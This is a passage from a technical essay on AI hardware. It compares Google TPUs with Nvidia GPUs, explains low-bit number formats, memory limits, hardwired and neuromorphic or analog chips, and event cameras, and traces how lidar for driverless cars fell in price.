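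The main computation was also stable. Nearly all of Google's neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so a matrix multiplier remained useful as the networks changed. Google's forecasts of the details were often wrong. Some people at Google had expected programs to supply large batches, but developers chose fast answers instead. Image networks, the focus of most academic chip designs, were only about 5% of the load. Transformers did not exist when Google designed the chip.

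Software made an unfamiliar chip much easier to use. Google's developers wrote their networks in TensorFlow, the company's programming framework, usually in 100 to 1,500 lines, and a compiler translated the code for a GPU or a TPU. Microsoft put FPGAs in its data centers at about the same time, in a project called Catapult, but getting the best speed from them required long programs in a hardware-design language. Catapult ran image networks 2.3 times as fast as an ordinary server, while the TPU ran them 40 to 70 times as fast as a slightly better one. That gap reflects differences in the chips as well as the software.

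General-purpose processors were also slower to catch up with specialized chips than they had been in the 1990s, when a tenfold lead over a workstation lasted little more than five years. By the 2010s, as Jouppi and colleagues note, many chip designers had concluded that large improvements in cost and energy would have to come from specialized hardware.

### GPUs and TPUs become more alike

Google's second TPU, in 2017, could train networks as well as run them, and it used the 16-bit bfloat16 format. That year, Nvidia's V100 GPU gained Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers with one instruction. According to Dally's talk, the V100 could do 15 trillion 32-bit operations a second with its ordinary circuits and 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second with its Tensor Cores. Dally predicted that whatever works in an accelerator will eventually become part of the GPU. The main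 remaining difference in the arithmetic hardware is that a TPU has a few large grids, while a GPU has hundreds of small ones.

Both lines have moved to smaller numbers, from 32 bits to 16, then 8 and now 4. Four bits can represent only 16 values. One common format has 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To make this usable, the software gives each small group of weights its own scale. For the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.05 and 0.58, it might choose a scale of 0.1. Dividing by the scale gives 1.2, −3.1, 0.5 and 5.8, and the nearest available values are 1, −3, 0.5 and 6. The chip stores those four values and the scale, which together represent 0.1, −0.3, 0.05 and 0.6. With a single scale for the whole network, a few very large values would force all the small ones to zero.

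Much of the gain in peak speed from Google's 2026 training chip, the TPU 8t, comes from a change of number format. A full group of these chips has 2.85 times the peak speed of a group of the previous generation, Ironwood. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) write in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the 8t's matrix unit. The slightly larger group contributes a factor of 1.04, which leaves a factor of 1.37 from other improvements to each chip.

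### Where Nvidia's gains came from

By Dally's figures, number formats and complex instructions together account for a factor of 200 in Nvidia's thousandfold gain in inference speed per chip. The remaining factor of five comes from manufacturing and from sparsity, the skipping of zero weights:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 |
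| Finer manufacturing | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| All four multiplied together | 1,000 |

The factor for sparsity is the weakest. It applies only if someone has prepared the network so that half its weights are zero in the right pattern. In his 2022 talk, Dally showed a 317-fold gain between 2012 and 2020, but half of the final figure came from counting the skipped operations, and without them the gain is 158-fold. Dally said it was surprisingly difficult to save energy with sparsity, because irregular patterns of zeros easily use more energy than they save.

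Manufacturing probably contributed more than the table's factor of 2.5, because finer manufacturing also made room for extra multipliers, which the table counts partly under instructions. Power consumption also rose, from 300 watts in 2012 to 400 in 2020.

The two largest sources of gain are nearly used up. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. By Dally's figures, fetching and decoding the best 8-bit matrix instruction adds only 16% to the energy of its arithmetic, so removing that overhead would save little. In 2022 Dally expected another factor of 2 to 2.5 from manufacturing. He also proposed 4-bit logarithmic numbers, which space their values by equal ratios instead of equal steps and have a worst-case rounding error of 9%, compared with 33% for 4-bit whole numbers. Another thousandfold gain per chip would need sources that are not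 in the table.

### What a dollar buys

Chip prices have risen along with speed. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Each dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each value, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement.

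The same measure gives a comparison between makers. These are Epoch AI's latest figures for several widely used chips, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price:

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Price that Epoch AI used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.65 | Sale price |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | Sale price |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | Sale price |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | Amazon's cost |
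| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | Google's cost |

The last column matters as much as the scores. Nvidia sells its chips at prices that include a relatively high profit margin. Google and Amazon mostly used their own chips or rented them out during this period, so Epoch AI counted what they paid their manufacturing partners. It warns that this makes the TPU and Trainium look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer. If Nvidia's price were 2.5 times its production cost, the GB300 would equal the TPU v6e when measured by production cost.

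The table is therefore poor evidence that Google designs better chips than Nvidia, but it describes Google's own choice fairly well. Google can get TPUs at cost or buy GPUs at their sale price, and on these figures the TPU does about two and a half times as much arithmetic per dollar.

### Memory and the work of agents

Arithmetic has improved much faster than the memory that feeds it. Most AI accelerators now use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. A thousand or more short wires connect each stack, so the processor can read many bits at once. Nvidia's main AI chips show how the two have grown:

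| Chip | Year | Peak operations per second | Number format | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.95 trillion | 32-bit | 0.25 TB/s |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.3 trillion | 16-bit | 0.73 TB/s |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 trillion | 16-bit | 0.9 TB/s |
| A100 | 2020 | 624 trillion | 8-bit | 2 TB/s |
| H100 | 2022 | 1,979 trillion | 8-bit | 3.35 TB/s |
| Rubin | 2026 | 50,000 trillion | 4-bit | 22 TB/s |

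Peak speed rose about 12,700-fold and bandwidth 88-fold. Smaller formats narrow the gap, since a 4-bit weight takes an eighth as long to read as a 32-bit one, but it remains large.

HBM is also hard to make in sufficient quantity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the supply of HBM and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor limited AI chip production in 2025, but the supply of processors did not.

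Memory matters most for AI agents, programs that work through a long task by calling a model repeatedly. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) released a benchmark of coding agents with conversations of up to a million tokens. More than 95% of the text the model needs at each step is already in its cache, so the chip does little new arithmetic but reads a lot from memory. At 128 kilobytes per token, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for a million tokens takes up 131 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Rubin has 288 gigabytes and would take 6 milliseconds to read the cache for each new token.

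Peak operations are a poor guide to this kind of work. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw computing could therefore run about 77% more agent work than a year before, probably because newer systems have more memory, more bandwidth and faster links between chips, which a count of operations leaves out. Forecasters who used raw computing to estimate how many agents the world can run would have missed more than half of that year's growth. Epoch AI considers peak speed a better guide for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic.

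### The chips of 2026

Google split its eighth generation of TPUs into separate chips for training and inference. Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, so Google had to predict the growing demand for inference several years ahead. The inference chip, the TPU 8i, has more memory and bandwidth than the training chip, the TPU 8t, but can do less arithmetic per second.

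Google also changed how it connects the inference chips. In a group of 1,024 chips wired as a three-dimensional grid, a message may have to cross up to 16 links to reach another chip. The 8i's new layout cuts the maximum to seven. This helps mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the model that may be on distant chips.

The table compares these chips with their main rivals. Its Trainium4 row uses the estimates in Head Topics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips*, which assume that Amazon's announced gains over Trainium3 apply to each chip. The last column uses Erdil's formula, applied to 4-bit weights, to give the number of users a chip must serve together before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights.

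| Chip | Peak 4-bit operations per second | HBM | Bandwidth | Users to balance reading and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | 12.6 quadrillion | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 483 |
| Google TPU 8i | 10.1 quadrillion | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 294 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35 to 50 quadrillion | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 398 to 568 |
| Amazon Trainium4 | 25 quadrillion | 288 GB | 24.5 TB/s | 255 |

Rubin has two peak speeds because Nvidia gives a lower figure for training than for inference. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that Amazon's cloud began renting out Rubin servers in December 2026, with 2.5 times the inference performance and nearly twice the training performance of GB300 servers. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom, Google's chip partner, had begun production shipments of the 8i by September 2026. However, Google Cloud's *Tensor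 Processing Units* still lists the whole eighth generation as "coming soon", including the 8i Max, which puts two 8i chips in one package, and the 8tx, a version of the 8t for confidential data, both added in November.

Broadcom's chief executive told investors that the 8i performs at least as well as Rubin, although the 8i's peak speed is between a fifth and a third of Rubin's. Broadcom has an obvious interest in that comparison. The claim might hold for work limited by memory and communication, but Rubin also has more than twice the 8i's bandwidth.

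Comparing single chips also leaves out how many can work together. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* says that Google can link 9,600 of its 8t training chips directly, while Nvidia's current systems link at most 576 GPUs in this way. It also reports that the 8t has 11.5% less memory bandwidth than Ironwood, apparently because Google chose an older type of HBM to reduce cost. The 8t needs large batches to make up for this, which training provides.

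### Chips for one step or one model

Some chipmakers have specialized further, building chips mainly for generating the answer, the stage of inference limited by memory. Nvidia licensed technology from the startup Groq in a reported $20 billion deal in December 2025 and unveiled its Groq 3 inference chip three months later.

Amazon's Trainium3SR, announced in December 2026, handles only the writing stage, while ordinary Trainium3 chips read the prompt. It uses static memory (SRAM) instead of HBM. SRAM sits among the processor's circuits and is much faster, but takes up far more space per bit. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) lists a whole system as having 512 gigabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 41,000 terabytes per second. Amazon says its Ergo model writes up to 2,200 tokens a second with both types of chip and a little over 400 with Trainium3 alone.

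At that bandwidth, the system could read its entire memory 80,000 times a second, so memory bandwidth no longer limits Ergo to 2,200 tokens. Arithmetic and communication between the chips probably do. However, Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights would take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so the whole model would fit on one system only if each weight used fewer than 4 bits.

Other designs limit which kinds of model the chip can run. In 2024 the startup Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only Transformers. It would lose most of its value if a different kind of network replaced Transformers.

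Taalas's HC1, which has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, is more specialized still. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes how one transistor both stores four bits and multiplies by them, so the chip never has to fetch a weight. At 4 bits per weight, a programmable chip would need 68 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about three times what Rubin has, to match HC1's 17,000 tokens a second for one user. The arithmetic would take only about 270 trillion operations a second, a seventh of the H100's 8-bit peak. Taalas says HC1 is 73 times as fast as an Nvidia H200 and uses a tenth of the power. That comparison is for a single user, and a GPU makes up much of the difference by serving many at once.

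In principle this is the Bell Labs resistor grid of 1986, whose weights nobody could change after manufacture. Taalas has reduced that problem but not removed it. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that a new model changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, and that Taalas says it can prepare the new design in about two months, not counting factory time. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024, so it was 19 months old when Taalas showed the chip. Taalas also used a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which made the model's answers somewhat worse.

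Size is another difficulty. HC1 holds 8 billion weights on a chip of 815 square millimeters, close to the largest that factories can make. The next version is for models of about 20 billion weights, and a model as large as Ergo would need 55 of those chips. All 55 would become useless for new work when a better model replaced it.

If a company replaces its model every year and a GPU lasts three years, the company would need three sets of hardwired chips in the lifetime of one set of GPUs. Ignoring any savings on electricity, each set would have to cost less than a third as much as GPUs with the same output to save money. Hardwired chips could make sense for a fixed task such as transcribing speech, where an old model may be good enough for years. They are harder to justify for customers who always want the most capable model. AMD, which in August 2026 agreed to buy Taalas, plans to run the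 hardwired chips alongside its GPUs, which can still run new models.

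## Chips and sensors modelled on nerve tissue

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of the power of one H100. Since the 1980s, neuromorphic engineers have tried to build electronics that work more like the brain. Their chips have run small networks on very little energy, but none has trained a leading AI model. Their cameras react faster than ordinary ones.

### Mead's case for computing with physics

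Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer whose ideas led Intel to ETANN, named the field and made the original argument for it. *Neuromorphic Engineering* (Mead, 2022) puts the argument in terms of energy. A digital computer uses far more energy for one operation than a transistor needs to switch. Mead attributes a factor of more than 1,000 to moving data, because charging a long wire takes much more energy than switching the transistor at its end. He attributes the rest to using many transistors for each operation.

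If a chip stores each weight as charge, as ETANN did, a single transistor can do an approximate multiplication. Mead estimates the power savings for a network with 400 layers of 50,000 units, which has 10¹² weights. A digital chip that held every weight would use about 1.5 watts to run the network 30 times a second. An analog chip could use 10,000 times less power, most of it in the 20 million circuits between layers.

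The estimate is optimistic. Noise builds up from layer to layer, so Mead expects that digital circuits would have to clean up the signals every few layers. Someone would also have to read and correct each weight repeatedly until it was right. At 100 microseconds per change, setting a trillion weights one after another would take three years.

In the late 1980s, Mead's student Misha Mahowald built the silicon retina, which put sensor and circuit on one chip. Each pixel produced a voltage that followed the logarithm of the brightness. A grid of resistors linked neighboring pixels and averaged their voltages, and an amplifier in each pixel output the difference between that pixel's voltage and the local average. A spot twice as bright as its surroundings therefore gave the same output in sunlight and in shade, and a blank wall gave almost none. The circuits took up most of each pixel, and an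 early version had only 48 by 48 pixels.

### Spikes, local memory and adjustable resistances

Later chips have used three separate ideas from nerve tissue, often without the other two.

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In the usual electronic version, each unit keeps a running total that leaks away. Suppose the total halves at every time step, each incoming spike adds a weight of 0.6, and the unit fires at 1. Spikes in three successive steps bring the total to 0.6, then 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, then 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, so the unit sends out its own spike and resets to zero. If the three spikes came two steps apart, it would not fire. The circuit adds weights without multiplying, and it is nearly idle when no spikes arrive.

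Nerve tissue also has no separate memory, since each connection stores its own strength. Chip designers imitate this by giving every small processing core its own memory for weights. This design helps ordinary networks without spikes just as much.

Analog arrays go further and multiply inside the memory, as the Bell Labs resistor grid did in 1986. Input wires cross output wires, and a device at each crossing stores a weight as its conductance. Ohm's law (current equals conductance times voltage) gives each product, and Kirchhoff's current law (currents that flow into a wire add up) gives each sum. Two inputs and two outputs are enough to show this, with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamps (µA):

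| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 0.2 volts | 0.2 × 10 µS = 2 µA | 0.2 × 20 µS = 4 µA |
| Input 2, 0.1 volts | 0.1 × 30 µS = 3 µA | 0.1 × 5 µS = 0.5 µA |
| Total current | 5 µA | 4.5 µA |

The array does all four multiply-accumulates at once without fetching any weights. The Bell Labs resistors had fixed resistances, but newer arrays use devices that a voltage pulse can adjust. In resistive memory, the pulse grows or breaks a tiny conducting path. In phase-change memory, it melts a spot of material that then cools into either a more conductive or a less conductive form.

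### TrueNorth and NorthPole

IBM's TrueNorth chip, announced in 2014, combined spikes with local memory. It had a million spiking units and 256 million connections spread over 4,096 cores. IBM tested it on detecting people, cyclists and vehicles in 400-by-240-pixel video at 30 frames a second. The chip used 63 milliwatts and found about 80% of the objects, and about 85% of its detections were right. IBM reported that it used 176,000 times less energy per spike event than a general-purpose processor, but that processor was simulating TrueNorth's spiking units, which is a very inefficient way to detect objects.

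Two years later, IBM tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. One chip classified about 1,250 pictures a second on 0.2 watts, or 0.16 millijoules per picture. Its accuracy was 83%, while conventional networks were already above 90%.

IBM dropped spikes for its next chip, NorthPole, but kept the local memory. In 2023 IBM reported that NorthPole, running the standard convolutional network ResNet-50, classified 25 times as many pictures per joule as an Nvidia GPU made with a comparable process. NorthPole has 224 megabytes of memory on the chip and uses none outside it, so models that don't fit need many chips.

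In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-weight language model on 84 NorthPole cards. With its weights cut to 4 bits, the model averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the 16-bit original. The system served 28 users at 2.8 milliseconds per token, or about 10,300 tokens a second in total. It drew 10 kilowatts, which works out to about one joule per token.

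DeBole and colleagues give no energy figure for a GPU. In the earlier ideal case for a 10-billion-weight model, an H100 serving 65 users generates 2,730 tokens a second and, at 700 watts, uses 0.26 joules per token. A real H100 running at a third of that speed would use 0.77 joules per token, not counting its server. NorthPole's total includes six servers that together draw 3.7 kilowatts even when idle, and its manufacturing process is several generations older, so it is hard to tell which chip is more energy-efficient. The figures don't suggest a large saving for the whole system. NorthPole has a clearer advantage in speed, generating 357 tokens a second for each user, compared with 42 for the ideal H100.

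NorthPole did much better with a smaller model. Sixteen cards ran a model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts of card power, or 0.024 joules per token. One likely reason is that the cards work as an assembly line, each holding part of the model. Twenty-eight users are enough to keep 16 cards busy but not 84, and the chips don't have enough memory to serve more users with conversations of that length.

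### Loihi 2

Intel's Loihi 2, from 2021, has over a hundred cores with their own memory, and its spikes can carry whole numbers. Intel still lists it as its newest neuromorphic chip in *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, which describes gains on small workloads in devices outside data centers. Recent measurements bear this out, though the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison:

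| Task | Result on Loihi 2 | Energy on Loihi 2 | Energy on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, one at a time | 90.9% correct | 0.36 mJ | 93.3 mJ |
| Spoken digits, simpler network, GPU takes 128 at once | 89.5% correct | 0.33 mJ | 6.5 mJ |
| Machine faults, without idle power | 99.6% ranked correctly | 0.043 mJ | 5.35 mJ |
| Machine faults, with idle power | 99.6% ranked correctly | 4.55 mJ | 9.54 mJ |
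| Writing text, per token | Benchmark average about 40 | 405 mJ (estimate) | 785 mJ |

The digit results come from *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (Meszaros, Knight and colleagues, 2025). The 259-fold gap in the first row is between Loihi 2 and a Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small computer for robots and similar devices. The Jetson spent much of its time launching tiny pieces of work, three per time step, and the gap fell to 20-fold when it processed 128 recordings together. It also used 32-bit weights, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. Meszaros and colleagues expect 8-bit weights to improve the Jetson's result about fourfold, which would leave a fivefold gap. The first row is closer to the situation of a voice-controlled gadget, which hears one speaker at a time. But the Jetson was simulating a spiking network, and an engineer would normally choose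 a network that suits the Jetson.

*Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (Nesbit, Vergara and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault detector trained on the sounds of a healthy toy car. Its network compresses each sound and reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction signals a fault. In clean recordings, the detector gave a faulty sound a higher anomaly score than a normal one 99.6% of the time. In noisy recordings from unfamiliar conditions, this fell to 65%, compared with 53% for the standard baseline.

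Loihi 2 used 126 times less energy than a V100-class server GPU for computation, but total energy use fell only to about half the GPU's because the 16-chip board drew 16 watts when idle. Nesbit and colleagues estimate that a single-chip system would draw 1.78 watts when idle. A monitor that checked one second of sound every second would then use 1,780 millijoules per second to stay switched on and 0.04 to compute. Lowering idle power would therefore save far more energy in such a product than making computation more efficient.

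Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million weights, almost all limited to three values. They ran one block of it on a chip and estimated that the whole model would run at 41.5 tokens a second, nearly three times the Jetson's speed with a conventional model of 500 million weights. The conventional model scored 51 on the benchmarks and theirs scored about 40, although much of that difference probably comes from the conventional model's better training. When reading a 16,000-token prompt, an H100 used a quarter of Loihi 2's energy per token, because it could process many tokens at once.

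*Robust PnP on a Neuromorphic Processor for Object Pose Estimation* (2026) also found that Loihi 2 used much less energy than a small conventional processor to work out an object's position and angle. Loihi 2 took a similar time, about 20 milliseconds, but was less accurate. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) tested sparse coding, the method that had gained less than deep belief networks from Raina's GPU in 2009. Loihi 2 again used much less energy, but it was slower than the GPU it was compared with.

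### Analog arrays in use

The largest neural network run on analog chips is still small. In 2023, IBM spread a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights over five phase-change chips. It got about 9.3% of words wrong, compared with 7.5% in software. Conventional computers did some of the steps between layers. Each chip reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. The equivalent figure for an Nvidia H100 at its 8-bit peak is 2.8 trillion, though its arithmetic is more exact.

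Higher figures usually come from narrower tasks. Flash's *Κίνα* reports that a resistive-memory chip from Peking University was up to 12 times as fast as advanced digital processors and over 200 times as energy-efficient. The chip split a large table of numbers into two smaller ones, a method the team used to recommend films and to compress pictures with almost the same image quality as exact arithmetic. 24 Kanal's *Забудьте про цифру* describes a chip from Politecnico di Milano, with two arrays of 64 by 64 cells, that was as accurate as digital computation on tracking and robot-arm calculations.

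Commercial chips are aimed at small devices. Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026) lists audio, wearables and always-on sensing as uses for the MLX200, a resistive-memory chip from the startup TetraMem. The company is aiming for 50 to 80 trillion operations per second per watt with the chip's successor, which will hold 64 million 4-bit weights (Peddie, 2026, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*). Holding all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B would take 125 of the successor chips. EnCharge, another startup, is aiming for 200 trillion operations per second on 8.25 watts with a plug-in card, or about 24 trillion per watt (Peddie, 2026, *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*).

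Digital circuits have adopted the same layout. Ohara (2026), in *半導体プロセスの新たな覇権!*, mentions an experimental Intel design that computes digitally inside its memory and reaches 147 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. That is nearly twice TetraMem's upper target, and the numbers it processes have more bits. Intel used a much newer manufacturing process than TetraMem, and a test circuit avoids some of the overhead of a complete product. Even so, putting memory and arithmetic together seems to provide much of the energy saving without analog signals.

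### Cameras that report only changes

The event camera is the clearest descendant of the silicon retina. Each pixel stores the logarithm of the brightness at its last signal. When the current value differs from the stored one by more than a set amount, perhaps 15%, the pixel sends its position, the time and whether the light rose or fell, then stores the new value. Pixels do this independently, within microseconds, and most send no signal when nothing moves. An early model from Zurich in 2008 had 128 by 128 pixels and used 23 milliwatts.

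This speed has improved working robots. In 2020, researchers at the University of Zurich flew a drone that dodged objects approaching at up to 10 meters per second. It took 3.5 milliseconds to detect an object and begin to react. At the top speed, the object moved 3.5 centimeters in that time. It can move 33 centimeters between pictures from an ordinary camera taking 30 a second, before any processing starts.

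The same group reported in 2024 that, on recorded driving scenes, adding an event camera to a car camera running at 20 frames per second gave the reaction time of a 5,000-frame-per-second camera, with about as much data as a 45-frame-per-second one. IBM built a low-power system in 2017 by connecting an event camera to TrueNorth. It recognized 11 hand gestures with 96.5% accuracy, about a tenth of a second after each gesture began, using less than 200 milliwatts.

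Event cameras usually work alongside ordinary ones because a motionless object produces almost no signal. They also have no equivalent of ImageNet, a large dataset of labelled images, because few people have a use for a stream of brightness changes.

### Why GPUs still train the leading models

Analog devices are inexact. If the 30 µS device in the example drifts to 27, the first output falls from 5 to 4.7 µA, an error of 6%. Random errors partly cancel in a large array, but errors from drift in one direction do not. Chips are usually improved by making their devices smaller, but *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) notes that simply shrinking a phase-change device can degrade its analog behavior.

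Converting the signals also takes a lot of energy. A bigger array needs fewer output conversions per multiply-accumulate, but its outputs span a wider range, so keeping the same precision requires a finer converter, which uses more energy. An array of 256 by 256 devices needs only one output conversion for every 256 multiply-accumulates. With inputs and weights from 0 to 15, each output can be anything up to 256 × 15 × 15 = 57,600. An 8-bit converter has 256 levels, so each level covers 225 units, which is as much as the largest single product. Chips that compute with light have the same problem. Jacobs, in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*, reports that most of the energy in the startup Neurophos's design goes into converting between light and electronics.

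Software is a weakness of the spiking chips. Meszaros and colleagues ran Loihi 2 with an unreleased patch and an early test version of Intel's programming tools, which only members of Intel's research community can get. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for operations that a GPU programmer gets from a standard library.

Training is the largest obstacle. A spiking unit's output jumps between zero and one, as in the on-off units of the 1960s, so backpropagation does not apply directly. One workaround adjusts the timing of spikes, which usually changes smoothly with the weights. Meszaros and colleagues used it to train weights and the delays between units, and the delays raised a simple layered network's accuracy on Loihi 2 from 68% to 88%. They trained the network on GPUs, and preparing the 8-billion-weight model for NorthPole likewise took eight H100 GPUs up to two weeks.

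Analog training is also difficult because backpropagation makes many tiny changes to each weight, while real devices change in uneven steps. Simon (2026), in *Tackling the AI energy problem*, describes a method from Cornell, IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute that corrects for these imperfections, but adds that it has a long way to go.

These obstacles affect the three ideas unequally. Local memory needs no new training method or conversion, and the largest AI companies already use it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI's fastest service tier runs on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, which keep much of their memory beside the arithmetic. Memory capacity still limits these chips, and Cerebras plans to stack more memory on top of them.

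### Will a shortage of power change this?

Naveen Rao, who founded the startup Unconventional AI in 2025, told a conference panel in April 2026 that energy had become the fundamental limit, and that raising electricity generation by 10% to 20% was a 20-year project (Choi (2026), in *80년 컴퓨팅의 규칙을 깨다*). His company wants to cut AI's energy use 1,000-fold by using the physics of circuits to compute, and it raised $475 million within months. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, possibly a neuromorphic one, with the brain's 20 watts as the benchmark (Peddie (2026), in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*).

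The 20-watt benchmark overstates the GPU's disadvantage, because one GPU serves many people. The H100 serving 65 users draws about 11 watts per user, though the model it runs is far less capable than a person. Electricity is also a small part of the cost. Running at 700 watts for three years, an H100 uses 18,400 kilowatt-hours, worth about $1,500 at 8 cents each, while the chip has sold for $25,000 or more. A buyer who can get enough power has little reason to accept worse software to halve the electricity bill.

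Rao's argument is stronger where a data center can't get more power. It could then do twice as much work with chips that used half the energy, whatever the price of electricity. But GPUs are improving too. By Dally's figures, Nvidia's inference speed per watt rose about 118-fold between 2012 and 2020, excluding sparsity. Much of that gain came from smaller number formats, which have little room left to shrink, so a rival chip that takes ten years to develop may compete with GPUs that improve more slowly than they did after 2012.

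A convincing result would be a complete system that ran a leading model as accurately as current GPUs with, say, a tenth of the energy per token. The measurement would have to include idle power, conversions and the host computers, and the GPUs would have to serve as many users at once as they do in practice. The system would also need to train a language model from scratch to the same score as GPUs with less total energy, and keep that advantage with a model ten times larger. Large orders from data-center operators short of power would be even better evidence.

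## Lidar in cars, from $75,000 to $200

Lidar, the laser rangefinder on the roofs of many driverless test cars, has become cheaper almost as quickly as computing. In 2007 a unit for a driverless car cost about $75,000. By 2025 a Chinese company was mass-producing units for about $200 each. Driverless taxis went into service between those years, so lidar is a good test of whether a cheaper sensor speeds up the systems that use it.

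### Measuring distance with light

A lidar sends out a very short laser pulse and times the reflection. The light covers the distance twice, so

distance = speed of light × time / 2

If an object is 200 meters away, the light travels 400 meters at 299.8 million meters per second and returns after 1.33 millionths of a second. A timing error of one billionth of a second would shift the measured distance by 15 centimeters. Velodyne, the Californian company that made the first widely used car lidars, gave a typical accuracy of 2 centimeters for its early HDL-32E. That accuracy requires timing to about 0.13 billionths of a second.

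The device repeats this measurement in many directions to produce a set of three-dimensional positions called a "point cloud". The HDL-32E spread 32 lasers over 40 degrees vertically. At its maximum range of 100 meters, neighboring rows of points were about 2.2 meters apart, so a standing adult could fit between them. The newer ATX, from the Shanghai company Hesai, has points as little as 0.08 degrees apart horizontally and 0.05 degrees vertically, according to Hesai's *2025 Annual Report*. At 200 meters, those points are 28 centimeters apart horizontally and 17 centimeters vertically, and about 17 of them would land on a pedestrian.

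A camera records the brightness and color in each direction but not the distance, so a small car nearby and a large truck far away can fill the same pixels. Software has to infer the distance from perspective, movement or the typical size of objects, or by comparing the pictures from two cameras. An object appears in slightly different places in the two pictures, and the shift shrinks as the distance grows. If the shift is five pixels at 200 meters, an error of one pixel gives a distance of 167 or 250 meters.

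Lidar also supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but it cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one. China Insights Consultancy's *Industry Report on Global LiDAR Industry* (2025), which Hesai commissioned for its stock-market listing, stresses that lidar measures distance directly but still describes cameras as the main tool for recognizing lanes and signs.

### The desert races and the Urban Challenge

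In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles with a prize of $1 million. No vehicle finished, and DARPA doubled the prize for 2005. David Hall, whose company Velodyne made audio equipment at the time, entered both races. According to New-Tech Guide's *VELODYNE LIDAR*, his team first used two video cameras to judge distance, and its vehicle covered 6.2 miles.

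For the 2005 race Hall built a spinning lidar about 30 inches wide that weighed nearly 100 pounds. It had 64 lasers, each aimed at a slightly different height, so every rotation produced 64 rings of distance readings around the vehicle. Hall's team covered 25 miles this time, while five other vehicles completed the course without his sensor.

Hall then gave up racing to sell the lidar as the HDL-64E. Five of the six vehicles that finished DARPA's Urban Challenge in 2007 used it to detect obstacles. According to Vision Systems Design, the winner, from Carnegie Mellon University, was one of them. The result is good evidence that the sensor was useful, but strong teams tend to buy the same good parts, and one team finished without it. The HDL-64E was more convenient than earlier lidars as well as more detailed. According to LIDAR Magazine's *Velodyne Introduces 3D Real-time Lidar Puck At $7,999*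 (2014), the alternatives were to combine several sensors that each scanned a flat slice, or to tilt one such sensor up and down.

### What the price figures compare

IEEE Spectrum reports that Google originally paid $73,000 for each HDL-64E, while Mobility Engineering Technology's *Lower-Cost Lidar Is Key to Self-Driving Future* gives a price of about $80,000. The figure of $75,000 is a round number between the two.

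| Device | Date of price | Price | Horizontal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne HDL-64E, 64 beams | 2007 | about $75,000 | 360° |
| Velodyne VLP-16, 16 beams | September 2014 | $7,999 | 360° |
| Velodyne VLP-16, 16 beams | January 2018 | $4,000 | 360° |
| Hesai ATX | 2025 | about $200 | 120° |

From the first row to the last, the average yearly fall is

1 − (200 / 75,000)^(1/18) = 0.28, or 28%

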